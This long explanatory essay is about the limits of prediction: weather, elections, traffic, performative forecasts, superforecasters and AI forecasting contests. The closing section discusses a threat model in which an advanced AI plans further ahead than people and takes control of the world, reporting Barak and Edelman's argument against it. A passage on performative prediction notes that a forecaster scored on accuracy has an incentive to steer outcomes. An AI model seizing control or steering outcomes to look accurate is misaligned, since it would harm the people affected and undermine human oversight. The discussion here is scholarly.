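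Nobody has settled what causes the paradox. *Estimating ensemble-mean anomaly correlations and the ratio of predictable components* (2026) cites a proposal by Hardiman and colleagues that models underestimate how much weather systems reinforce the larger circulation. *A hypothesis on ergodicity and the signal-to-noise paradox* (2023) suggests that the atmosphere has several preferred states, which can make the usual statistics misleading.

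Chance may explain part of the signal-to-noise paradox. *Ensemble reliability and the signal-to-noise paradox in ECMWF subseasonal forecasts* (Roberts and Vitart, 2024) examined large ensembles from 80 starting dates. The forecasts generally passed tests of reliability, given the sampling uncertainty, but the ratio was still unusually high at some lead times. An earlier statistical analysis, cited in *Signal and noise in regime systems*, found the effect too large to be due to chance. Models probably do understate the predictability of some seasonal averages, though by an uncertain amount. The paradox is not evidence that daily weather can be predicted further ahead.

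### Roads and districts

A city's rush-hour pattern is predictable weeks ahead, even though past movements leave some uncertainty about where each person will go next. The speed on one road is much harder to predict. On the Los Angeles benchmark, the ST-GFM model's root-mean-square error for one detector an hour ahead was 6.3 miles per hour. If the errors at all 207 detectors were independent, the error for the average speed across them would be 0.4 miles per hour. If the errors had a correlation of 0.1 between detectors, which rain across the whole city might produce, it would be 2.0.

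A district's election result combines the national swing with local surprises. Averaging over districts cancels out much of the local surprise but not the error that polls share, which limits how much easier the national share is to predict. A district's result can even be easier to predict than the national one. The winner of a safe district, for example, may be obvious years ahead, when nobody knows which party will win nationally.

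### Why "who wins" can be the hardest question

Who wins is the coarsest fact about a two-candidate election, since it takes a single bit to record. Suppose a forecast gives one candidate 50.5% of the vote, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. That candidate loses only if the forecast is more than half a point too high. Half a point is a quarter of the standard deviation, so the favourite wins about 60% of the time.

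Halving the error to 1 point raises the favourite's chance of winning only to about 69%. The Brier skill score, measured against a coin toss, rises from 0.04 to 0.15. To be 95% sure of the winner, the forecaster would need to cut the error from 2 points to 0.3. Final-week polls have barely improved since the 1940s. If the forecast gave the favourite 54% of the vote instead, the favourite would have a 98% chance of winning even with the original 2-point error.

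Averaging discards detail and lets many small errors cancel. Asking who wins also discards detail, but one small error can reverse the answer when the vote is close. A forecaster can therefore predict vote shares very accurately and still do little better than chance at naming the winners of close elections.

### When the details decide the outcome

One way to test whether an agent can ignore the details is to change only the details, keep the coarse state fixed, and see whether the coarse outcome changes. Twin experiments do nearly this for the weather. Two simulations that start from almost the same state on 26 June will have very different weather maps by the end of July, because the tiny initial differences determine where the storms are on a given day. But those differences have almost no effect on whether July is warmer than January.

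Small details matter most when the system amplifies them. Lorenz's 1975 paper estimates that errors at the smallest scales reach full size within a fraction of a day. About a day later, they have caused errors of about one degree and one metre per second in the larger weather patterns, and those errors keep growing. Yet Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that neural networks trained on coarse-grained data can forecast large-scale weather for about nine days, so coarse information can be enough for a while even when the details eventually decide the outcome.

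Details also decide outcomes near a threshold. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million. A perfect forecast of the national vote would have pointed to the wrong winner, since Al Gore received more votes nationwide. The result had large consequences, because the two men would have governed differently for at least four years. Similarly, when a motorway is near the volume at which traffic breaks down, a jam may depend on the gaps between individual cars.

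Averaging also fails when one item is far larger than the rest. Suppose 99 storms in a season each cause one million dollars of damage and another causes 99 million. Half of the season's damage then depends on the path of that one storm. A forecaster who predicted the number of storms exactly could still be wrong about the total damage by half.

Some coarse forecasts are reliable only because their subject seldom changes. Lorenz notes that a forecast that the next ice age will not have begun a century from now is almost certain to be excellent. He also considers systems that stay in one climate for a long time and then move to another. In such a system, a forecast of "no change" would do well nearly all the time but fail at the transition, which may be when an agent most needs a forecast.

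A coarse forecast can give the odds of details it does not contain. AI models predicted the track of Typhoon Saola in 2023 fairly well for the first few days but had trouble predicting its strength. Beucler and colleagues describe a small statistical model that used the coarse forecast of the storm's surroundings to estimate its maximum wind, which recovered much of the missing skill.

How useful such odds are depends on what the agent has at stake. An insurer with 10,000 houses spread around the world can do well without knowing which will flood, because the losses partly average out. If all the houses are in one city, the losses are highly correlated and the insurer needs to know where the typhoon will go. Someone whose plans depend on a single close election is in much the same position. A forecaster who halves the error will still name the wrong winner about three times in ten.

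## Forecasts that change what they forecast

Some forecasts are reflexive, meaning that publishing or using them changes the outcome they are about. A forecast of a traffic jam can send enough drivers onto other roads to prevent the jam, and a forecast that a candidate will win easily may persuade some of that candidate's supporters not to vote. Weather forecasts are not reflexive, because a forecast of rain may keep people off the beach but does not affect whether it rains.

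Forecasts that affect their own outcomes are hard to score. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a forecast that a disease will spread. If the forecast leads to drastic public health measures, it may look badly wrong afterwards, even if it was right about what would have happened without them.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because publishing a forecast could make it false, according to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025).

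### Finding the forecast that comes true

Two papers published in 1954 reached a more hopeful conclusion. Herbert Simon wrote about election forecasts, and Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, wrote about forecasts of a commodity's price. Both showed that at least one forecast will come true even after it is published, if the outcome has upper and lower bounds and depends continuously on the forecast.

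If the forecaster publishes a vote share of 0%, the result cannot be lower than the forecast, and if the forecaster publishes 100%, it cannot be higher. So as the published number rises from 0 to 100, the result starts at or above the forecast and ends at or below it. If the result never jumps, the two must be equal at some point. The 1954 papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this argument to many quantities at once.

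Suppose a candidate would get 52% if nobody published a forecast, but loses 0.2 points for every point by which the published forecast *P* exceeds 50%:

vote = 52 − 0.2 × (P − 50)

If the forecaster publishes 52%, the candidate gets 51.6%. Setting the vote equal to *P* gives *P* = 62 ÷ 1.2, or about 51.7%, and that forecast comes true. The forecaster could also find this forecast by trial and error, since publishing 51.6% produces a vote of 51.68%, and publishing 51.68% produces a vote of 51.66%.

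Trial and error fails if voters respond strongly to the forecast. Suppose the candidate loses 1.5 points, instead of 0.2, for each point added to the forecast. If 52% were published, the candidate would get 49% of the vote and lose. Publishing 49% would produce 53.5%, and publishing 53.5% would produce 46.75%, so each correction makes the next error larger. A forecast of 50.8% would come true, but only a forecaster who understood how voters respond could go straight to that number.

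Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in predicting social events is making a correct private forecast. But Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster in their argument must know exactly how people will respond to the forecast, including how far they will believe it, so a true forecast may exist that no one can find.

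### When the response jumps or is unknown

Sometimes no single forecast can be accurate. Perdomo gives an example in which an event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. Every forecast is wrong by a point. A forecaster who chose at random between 50% and a slightly higher number would be right on average, because the errors would cancel. Real responses can jump like this when people act on a threshold. For example, school counsellors give extra attention to students whose predicted chances fall below a fixed level.

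Jumps should matter less in a large electorate. Each voter makes a yes-or-no choice, but voters change their minds at different points, so the total changes fairly smoothly. One powerful person's decision does not average out like this. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) mentions James Comey, the FBI director who told Congress shortly before the 2016 US election that he was reopening an investigation into Hillary Clinton's e-mails. Comey later said he had felt it was his duty because he was certain she would win. If forecasts contributed to that certainty, a less confident forecast might have made the final week of the campaign quite different.

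*Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) considers forecasts that a policymaker acts on. A forecaster who knows how the policymaker will react should correct for it in full, but if the reaction is uncertain, the most accurate forecast is generally biased. In the election example, suppose each published point above 50% is equally likely to lower the candidate's vote share by 0.7 points or raise it by 0.3. The average response is still a loss of 0.2 points, so publishing 51.67% would be right on average, with a typical error of 0.83 points. Publishing 51.42% would be 0.3 points too low on average, but it would reduce the typical error to 0.77 points because the forecast is closer to 50%, where the uncertain response has less effect.

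A forecaster can also learn to be right on average without knowing in advance how people will respond. Perdomo uses a method that records past forecasts and their outcomes. For each new forecast, it searches the record for a number at which the errors of similar past forecasts cancel out. By Perdomo's formula, about 25,000 forecasts are enough to bring the average error within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, provided people keep responding in the same way. That figure covers the worst case, and far fewer would often be enough. A large map service can collect 25,000 outcomes quickly, but US presidential elections, held every four years, would take 100,000 years to produce that many.

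There may be a further obstacle to forecasting markets. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

### Do election forecasts keep voters at home?

Westwood and colleagues tested whether people respond differently to a candidate's chance of winning than to the candidate's expected share of the vote. In their first experiment, 4,151 Americans read about an imaginary Senate race. Some saw a forecast of the vote share, some the chance of winning, and some both. People told that their preferred candidate would get 55% of the vote expected 56.5% on average. People told that the candidate had the equivalent 87% chance of winning expected 64.6%. Nearly 9% of those who saw only the chance of winning gave almost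 the same number when asked to estimate the vote share.

The second experiment was a five-round game with 1,171 players. Players started with $15 and were randomly assigned to one of two teams. Before each round, they saw a randomly generated forecast and decided whether to pay $1 to vote for their team. They gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Voting fell by 3.4 points when the forecast odds moved 20 points away from even, and by 6.9 points when they moved 40. Changes in the forecast vote share had no detectable effect on voting.

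A game is weak evidence about real elections. People vote out of duty or loyalty as well as for gain, and around 93% of participants in the first experiment said they would vote, whichever forecast they saw. But the effect in the game did not depend on how good players were with probabilities, and telling them the group was much larger did not weaken it. Players seemed to have only a rough sense of whether their vote might matter, rather than calculating the chance that it would decide the result.

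Lower turnout does not necessarily change who wins. If a forecast keeps equal numbers of each side's supporters at home, a tied race remains a tie. If it lowers turnout from 60% to 56.6% on only one side of a tied race, that side loses by 2.9 points. Players were less likely to vote when the odds were lopsided, whichever team the forecast favoured. But Westwood and colleagues argue that forecasts in 2016 had a one-sided effect, because the websites that published them had mostly left-leaning audiences. Clinton lost Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by less than one point each, though in *Response to FiveThirtyEight’s Podcast about our paper* they acknowledge that their work cannot show definitively whether forecasts played a decisive role.

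Evidence from real elections also suggests that people are less likely to vote when the result seems settled. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after the release of exit polls. A forecast probably couldn't lower turnout nearly as much, because it leaves much more doubt about the result. In American field experiments, telling people by phone that a race was close increased turnout, but telling them by postcard did not, perhaps because many never read the postcard.

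Forecasts and polls might also change which candidate people support. In a survey experiment by Besco (2016), American partisans were less likely to back a candidate who was far behind in the polls. Fleitas (1971), in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects in Minimal-Information Elections*, found that poll results alone did not make people switch. *On public Opinion Polls* finds that in elections for US governor between 1990 and 2005, leaders beat their polling margin only when the electorate was closely divided. Researchers still disagree about whether leaders usually gain or lose ground, according to *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910*. An election forecaster may therefore not know whether a forecast will help or hurt the leader, or by how much.

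### Sending everyone down the same detour

Drivers can respond to a forecast within minutes, and a navigation app gives each of them specific advice. Palacio-Vera gives traffic jams as an example of people doing the opposite of what they expect others to do. If everyone takes a road because they expect it to be empty, the road fills up.

An example shows how an app can cause this. Suppose a crash has slowed a motorway, so that the trip takes 40 minutes. A detour takes 20 minutes when empty, plus 0.04 minutes for every car that uses it. The app has 1,000 users approaching, too few to affect the motorway queue much.

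| Users sent to the detour | Detour | Motorway | Average for the app's users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 minutes | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 250 | 30 minutes | 40 minutes | 37.5 minutes |
| 500 | 40 minutes | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 1,000 | 60 minutes | 40 minutes | 60 minutes |

An app that only measures current conditions reports that the detour takes 20 minutes. If all 1,000 users take it, the trip takes an hour. The next group of drivers then sees that the motorway is faster and stays on it, which empties the detour again. The advice can keep switching back and forth because each group's choice changes the travel times it was based on.

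An app that anticipates how drivers will respond to its forecast can send half its users each way and correctly forecast 40 minutes for both routes. It has to choose which users to send each way, because if they all picked the faster route themselves, they would move together as soon as one route became slightly faster. On a real road, the forecast's effect on traffic depends on how many drivers follow the app and how many extra cars the detour can take.

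### A true forecast or a good outcome

The forecast of 40 minutes is correct but saves the drivers no time, because their trip would have taken 40 minutes without the detour. Sending only 250 cars on the detour would save each of those drivers ten minutes without delaying anyone else. But if the app told everyone that the detour took 30 minutes, more drivers would take it until it no longer saved any time.

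Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, make a similar distinction for machine-learning models. They call prediction "performative" when the choice of model changes the data the model is about. A model is performatively stable if no other model would have better predicted the outcomes that this one produced. It is performatively optimal if no other model, had it been used instead, would have better predicted the outcomes that followed. Dwork, Hays and colleagues (2024), in *From Fairness to Infinity*, point out that this second comparison is counterfactual. A forecaster can check stability using the record of what happened, but checking optimality requires knowing what would have happened after a different forecast.

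The optimal forecast depends on the goal. If the goal is accuracy, it can be far from the stable forecast, as Perdomo's example with the one-point jump shows. A forecaster who always says about 50% is right on average, since the event happens about half the time, but gets a Brier score of 0.25, no better than a coin toss. A forecaster who says 0% brings the event's probability down to 1% and gets a Brier score of 0.01. The stable forecast of about 50% is the least accurate one available, so a forecaster judged only on accuracy has a reason to steer events towards whatever is easiest to predict. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, also found that methods for reaching a stable model can end up at the model with the largest error.

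A false forecast may lead to a better outcome than an accurate one. Suppose an epidemic would infect 100,000 people if no forecast were published, but for every ten cases forecast, people take precautions that prevent eight. A forecast of about 55,600 cases would come true. If the forecast were 100,000, only 20,000 people would be infected, so it would be wrong by 80,000. Most people would prefer the second outcome, although the error would probably make them less willing to believe the next forecast.

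### What a better forecaster gains

A forecaster who can model how people respond to the forecast removes an error that more polls or road sensors would not. This gain may be small for elections, because ignoring the response in the first example causes an error of 0.4 points, while final polls typically miss by about 2 points. The gain could be much larger on roads, where drivers respond quickly and the forecaster gets new evidence about their response every day.

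Modelling the response is harder when several forecasters publish at once. Suppose two apps have 500 users each. If each app ignores the other, both will calculate that the detour has room for all their own users and send them there, and the trip will again take an hour. If each app's forecast assumes that the other will send everyone, both will keep their users on the motorway and the detour will stay empty. Each could have complete information about the road and its own users and still be wrong, because the travel time also depends on the other app's advice. A shared forecast would avoid this problem. Kakade and Foster show in *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium* that when all players in a repeated game act on one suitably calibrated public forecast, that forecast is often close to a Nash equilibrium, where nobody could do better by changing only their own choice.

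Election forecasters already affect one another. On the night of the 2018 US midterms, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight misread partial vote counts and briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House. Westwood and colleagues report that the Republicans' odds on the betting market PredictIt rose above 50% at about the same time, and yields on US government bonds rose slightly. A forecaster who treated the market as independent confirmation would have counted the same mistake twice.

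A forecast issued months before an election also gives people more time to respond. Campaigns can move money and staff to different states, and donors can give up on a candidate. Far fewer people make these decisions than vote, so their choices are less likely to average out. If a new forecaster proved much more accurate than existing ones, people would probably trust it more and respond more strongly. Records of how people reacted to earlier forecasts would then lead it to underestimate their reaction to the next one.

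## Contests between forecasters of different ability

Contests come closest to isolating what better reasoning adds to a forecast, because everyone answers the same questions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock first collected forecasts, over about two decades, from 284 experts who gave opinions on politics and economics for a living. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner write that the experts' accuracy fell as they looked further ahead, approaching chance at five years. Simple rules, such as assuming that a recent trend would continue, did better than most of the experts. But few of the experts had ever kept track of how accurate their forecasts were, so people who did might have been able to predict further ahead.

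### Superforecasters at 300 days

In 2011 a US government research agency started a four-year forecasting tournament on world events. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers and others, won it with thousands of volunteers. Each year the project named the most accurate 2% superforecasters. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead.

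Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites an even larger gap from a 2015 paper by Mellers and colleagues. Superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. The two results are compatible, since anyone who matches regular forecasters' 60-day accuracy should beat their 100-day accuracy.

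This is the best evidence that a more capable forecaster can see further, but where accuracy falls slowly with lead time, a small advantage can be enough to see five times as far. Suppose regular forecasters are right 80% of the time at 60 days and lose one percentage point for every 60 days after that. Someone who is four points better at every lead time would make a fifth fewer errors at 60 days and would still be right 80% of the time at 300 days. In a weather forecast whose errors double every day and a half, making the error a fifth smaller would add only about half a day.

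Much of the project's accuracy came from choosing good forecasters. Its combined forecast, which gave more weight to people with better records, beat the average of ordinary forecasters by more than 60%. AI Impacts notes that individual superforecasters did almost as well as the combination. Their success was not mainly luck, because about 70% of superforecasters kept that status from one year to the next, according to Tetlock and Gardner. They also report that about an hour of training improved accuracy by roughly 10%, and that teams were 23% more accurate than people working alone. People who practised more were also more accurate, although that may be because keen forecasters practise more.

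The project also beat a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies by 25 to 30%, even though the analysts trading there could read classified reports. Better inference evidently made up for worse observations. But Satopää and colleagues (2021) split the superforecasters' advantage into bias, noise and information, and found that the largest part came from reduced noise. Reducing noise cannot by itself enable a forecaster to beat the baseline.

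### Small gains from markets and rich data

The best forecasters may not be much better than a simple formula, even if they are much better than ordinary forecasters. Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010) compared prediction markets with simple formulas for American football and films' box-office takings, as Scott Alexander describes in his Astral Codex Ten essay *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* The football formula used only home advantage and each team's win-loss record, and the film formula used the number of screens and the volume of web searches. The markets' root-mean-square error was about 3% smaller than the formula's for football and 6% smaller for films.

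Alexander objects that sports leagues try to make results unpredictable, for example with salary caps that keep teams evenly matched. Goel and colleagues had anticipated this and looked separately at games between a team with a winning record and a team with a losing one. In those games, a formula that used only which team was at home had an error of 15.1 points. Adding the teams' win-loss records cut the error to 13.5. The best market, whose traders could also consider injuries, tactics and the weather, had an error of 13.0, only half a point lower.

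The result may reflect the nature of football more than the limits of forecasting. Metaculus asks mostly about world events, and its professional forecasters have a Brier score about 0.13 better than someone who always says 50%, compared with 0.04 for the football markets. Alexander concludes that the professionals have already removed three times as much uncertainty as the football result would suggest exists. But 50% is a very weak baseline for world events. Anyone can beat it on a question such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month, so an unknown part of the 0.13 takes no skill.

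Life outcomes seem even harder to predict than football. In the Fragile Families Challenge, Salganik and colleagues (2020) gave 160 teams data on more than 4,000 American families, with thousands of variables covering a child's life from birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including school grades and eviction. Relative to always predicting the average, the best entries had a skill of about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A regression with four variables did almost as well.

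In this challenge, 160 teams using different methods reached much the same limit when predicting about six years ahead. The limit applies to those data, because a survey cannot record the teacher a child will have at thirteen, and the teams had few families to learn from compared with the number of variables. Still, the result shows that applying more methods and more computation to a fixed set of observations can improve predictions very little.

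### AI forecasters on ForecastBench

Language models have improved quickly at forecasting. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports that GPT-4 did not significantly beat a constant forecast of 50% in a live tournament in 2023. A year later, the combined forecasts of twelve models were about as accurate as those of a crowd of 925 people over three months.

The main comparison of models with superforecasters is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It generates "dataset" questions automatically from sources such as economic statistics and share prices, and takes "market" questions from prediction platforms. Nobody knows the answers when the forecasters reply, so a model cannot have memorized them.

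The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that the best AI system came from the company Cassi AI. If that system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. The figure was about 15% for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters, the first AI to do so.

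The human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute has to estimate how the same people would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the forecasters also worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its own project's experiments support the point about working alone rather than in teams. A reader's comment on Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* complains instead that the benchmark favours the humans by comparing single models with the median of many superforecasters. Taking a median cancels some individual errors.

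On market questions, a forecaster can also simply copy the market price. Good Judgment cites an earlier finding by the institute that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, compared ForecastBench entrants with the prices they received. Of the 527 entrants with enough results to test, 442 did worse than the price, and none clearly did better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to clearly beating the price. Their near-tie may therefore be between two forecasters who are both only slightly better than the market price.

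### The Metaculus contests

Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having ten professional forecasters, called Pros, compete each season. It hides their answers from the bots, which are AI systems built by companies and hobbyists, and compares the Pros' combined forecasts with those of the ten best bots. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means the Pros gave the actual outcome about 1.22 times the probability the bots did, and a score of −1 means about 1.01 times. The table gives the results from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

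| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | Statistically clear win for the Pros |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots caught up with the Pros between mid-2025 and early 2026, after a year of no clear progress. The Pros are still slightly ahead, but the gap could easily be due to chance. The Pros look stronger when compared individually. In the summer, four of the ten beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

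Combining the bots' forecasts improves accuracy only up to a point. In the spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros and teams of two to ten scored around −2, according to Metaculus. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Many bots use the same few language models and news services, so they probably share errors that averaging cannot remove, as pollsters do.

The Metaculus Cup is open to everyone, and on 5 September 2026 an AI won it for the first time. AIs also took second and fifth place. Hindustan Times reports that Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the winning bot, which beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

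The win surprised forecasters, who earlier in the summer had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. But a Cup has only about fifty questions, and the ranking changes a lot from season to season. Only two of the humans in the spring's top ten were in the top ten partway through the summer. The entrants are also not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with the startup Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

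All these results come from forecasts with short lead times. The spring questions for bots and Pros opened from January and closed by May, and the Cup also lasts about four months. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the ForecastBench questions with known answers are mostly those with the shortest lead times.

### What the AI forecasters do better

The startups' claims go well beyond the contest results. One of Preseen's developers says he used AI to turn $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. FutureSearch, another startup, claims to be beating the stock market. Companies that lost money have no reason to advertise it. Even a real profit is weak evidence of how far ahead a system can predict, because a bot can make money by reading an announcement a few minutes before other traders do. Alexander thinks speed and diligence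 explain much of the success, since a bot can check hundreds of markets a week.

Diligence also matters in contests. Preseen's system read Amharic election results in documents from Ethiopia's election board to answer one Cup question, and monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans to answer another.

FutureSearch's *Forecasting accuracy scales with research* tries to measure how much such searching improves forecasts. The company collected 52,000 facts from its AI systems' earlier forecasts and gave the relevant ones to two AI forecasters. The Brier score improved by 0.0022 for the forecaster based on Claude Opus 5 and by 0.0166 for the one based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which started out weaker. Accuracy was still rising when the collection reached its full size. The answers varied much less when FutureSearch repeated only the final judgment, on the same facts, than when the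 AI also searched again. The researchers conclude that the systems are limited more by their searching than by their reasoning.

Some facts are so hard to find that a single search has only a 5% chance of finding them. Fourteen independent searches have a 51% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁴) of at least one success. A person would rarely search that many times, but an AI can do so easily.

FutureSearch, which sells forecasts, ran this test on past questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* cautions against trusting claims of superhuman accuracy from such tests, because information from after the forecast date can leak in, though FutureSearch did exclude facts with later dates. If FutureSearch's conclusion is right, much of the AI systems' progress has come from collecting more of the existing observations, and less from drawing deeper conclusions from the same ones.

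Progress of that kind may not carry over to longer lead times. For example, one fact in the collection is that the International Monetary Fund's calendar, as of 15 May 2026, showed no meeting about Lebanon before 1 July. That nearly settles a question about June, but it doesn't help with a question about the following year. Nobody had written that year's calendar yet, so more searching in May would not have found it.

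### How much room is left above the best humans

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams with simple software. They think most of the remaining error comes from chance in the events, and that people are already close to the limit of how accurate such forecasts can be.

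Near-parity does not refute this prediction. It would be false only if AI systems kept improving and left the Pros clearly behind. Alexander puts the chance of that at about 70%, and in Astral Codex Ten he tries to estimate how far ahead they could get. He uses a scale on which an average person scores 0, Metaculus's Pros score 35, the best human team scores 40 to 50 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. He then makes three guesses about the best possible AI:

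- It beats the best people by as much as prediction markets beat the simple formulas of Goel and colleagues. Its score is then 56.
- It beats Samotsvety, a team of exceptional forecasters, by as much as Samotsvety beats ordinary superforecasters. Its score is 65.
- It beats people by as much as chess programs do, which he takes to be a handicap of about three pawns. Its score is 85.

To illustrate these scores, he imagines events that a prediction market gives a 50% chance and that then happen. On average, the three AIs would have given these events a 54%, 56% and 62% chance.

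An average of 54% looks tiny, but it hides forecasts that differ a good deal from the market's. Suppose the AI says 64% for half of all the events priced at 50% and 36% for the other half, and that events happen as often as it says. It then gave the events that happened an average of 0.64 × 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.36, or 54%. In general, if *v* is the variance of a well-calibrated AI's forecasts for these events,

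average probability given to events that happen = 0.5 + 2v

The market's expected Brier score is 0.25 and the AI's is 0.25 − *v*, so the AI's skill relative to the market is 4*v*.

| Average for events that happen | Typical distance from 50% | Skill relative to the market |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | 14 points | 0.08 |
| 56% | 17 points | 0.12 |
| 62% | 24 points | 0.24 |

An AI that could reliably move a price by 14 points would be valuable to professional bettors and planners. But three-quarters of the market's squared error on these questions would remain even under the most generous of the three guesses.

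None of the three guesses measures how much anyone could know about the events. The first is based on the assumption that the next gap will be the same size as one between two existing methods. The second depends on Samotsvety's score of 50, which Alexander took from the team's own website. One of his reviewers thought 40 was more realistic. With a score of 40, the team's lead over the Pros would be 5 points instead of 15, and the same reasoning would put the best possible AI at 45 instead of 65.

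In chess, both players see the whole board and the rules involve no chance, so a stronger player's advantage comes entirely from inference. Forecasters also fall short because facts are missing or do not exist yet, and chess offers no guide to how much of their shortfall this explains. Alexander's reply to a similar objection, that he only wants to know how far people fall short of the best possible play, does not solve this problem. He acknowledges that his conversions between scales are rough, calling them "napkin math" done partly with AI.

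Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction and Alexander's lower figures could both be right, depending on what counts as meaningful. An AI with a skill of 0.08 relative to the market would be better than the market by any strict test. On questions priced at 50%, its average advantage would reach twice its standard error after about 190 questions, so a few seasons of contests could reveal it. Many people would still say that the AI and the market were about equally uncertain.

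### Accuracy at longer lead times

Alexander's scale gives each forecaster a single score for both short-term and long-term questions. But a forecaster's horizon depends on how fast their accuracy falls as they predict further ahead, and this rate can differ between two forecasters who do equally well on short-term questions. The table shows three hypothetical forecasters whose skill falls linearly with time.

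| Lead time | Ordinary forecaster | Better, same horizon | Better, longer horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 months | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 12 months | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |

A four-month contest could show that both of the better forecasters beat the ordinary one. The two would be hard to tell apart, because their 0.04 difference in skill at four months is only about 0.01 in Brier score. A year ahead, only one of them can still predict anything useful.

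The closest real equivalent of this table is the Good Judgment Project's comparison of forecasters at 60, 100 and 300 days. Studies of longer-range forecasts mostly compare different kinds of expertise. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and specialists about risks to humanity. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well on the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025. Tetlock and colleagues (2023) examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons but not at predicting which borders would change, so the value of extra knowledge at long range seems to depend on the subject.

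There is almost no evidence of this kind for AI. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the startup Mantic, believes that people still forecast better than AI over periods of years, but good AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have checked. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes the ideal experiment, which is to remove all knowledge of recent events from an AI and then have it forecast them. Researchers could train a large and a small model on the same text from before 2000, say, and compare their skill one, five and twenty years ahead. They would have to keep all information about later events out of the training text, and the models would have less text to learn from than today's do.

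In early 2027, Metaculus will open a contest to people and AI systems with questions that resolve by the end of the year, extending the lead time from four months to nearly twelve. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest*, it should have about 35 questions. That is too few to measure a small difference in skill at any lead time.

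## What the limits imply for a more capable agent

An agent usually forecasts in order to get something done. Some people who worry about advanced AI fear a system that would plan further ahead than everyone else and take control of the world. In 2022 the computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, argued that the limits of prediction make this unlikely. Their argument has four steps:

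1. The further ahead anyone looks, the more uncertain the outcome becomes.
2. Beyond some lead time, the most sophisticated forecast is no better than a simple rule, which takes only modest ability to use.
3. A long-range strategy depends on long-range prediction.
4. A superior intelligence therefore has little advantage in long-range strategy over people who use AI for short-range work.

Barak and Edelman imagine two firms, one run entirely by AI and the other with a human chief executive, AI engineers and AI advisers. The engineers do short-range work, such as designing a bridge, which people can check as soon as the design is done. Nobody can judge a strategy for raising the firm's value over ten years until the firm has tried it. They expect AI to surpass people in engineering and hacking, but they expect an AI chief executive to have a much smaller advantage over a human one, if any.

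### Where simple forecasts catch up

Barak and Edelman support their argument with a graph of weather forecasts, whose accuracy has improved over the years but still falls steeply with lead time. ECMWF's record has the same shape. But its forecasts now remain better than simple ones for several days longer than they did in 1980, so it would have been a mistake to treat the 1980 limit as fixed.

For day-to-day weather, simulations suggest a real limit at around two weeks. Nobody has comparable simulations for companies or countries, and errors there may grow much more slowly. The average error of election polls taken 175 days before the vote is only twice that of polls taken on the eve, while errors in weather forecasts double in a day or two.

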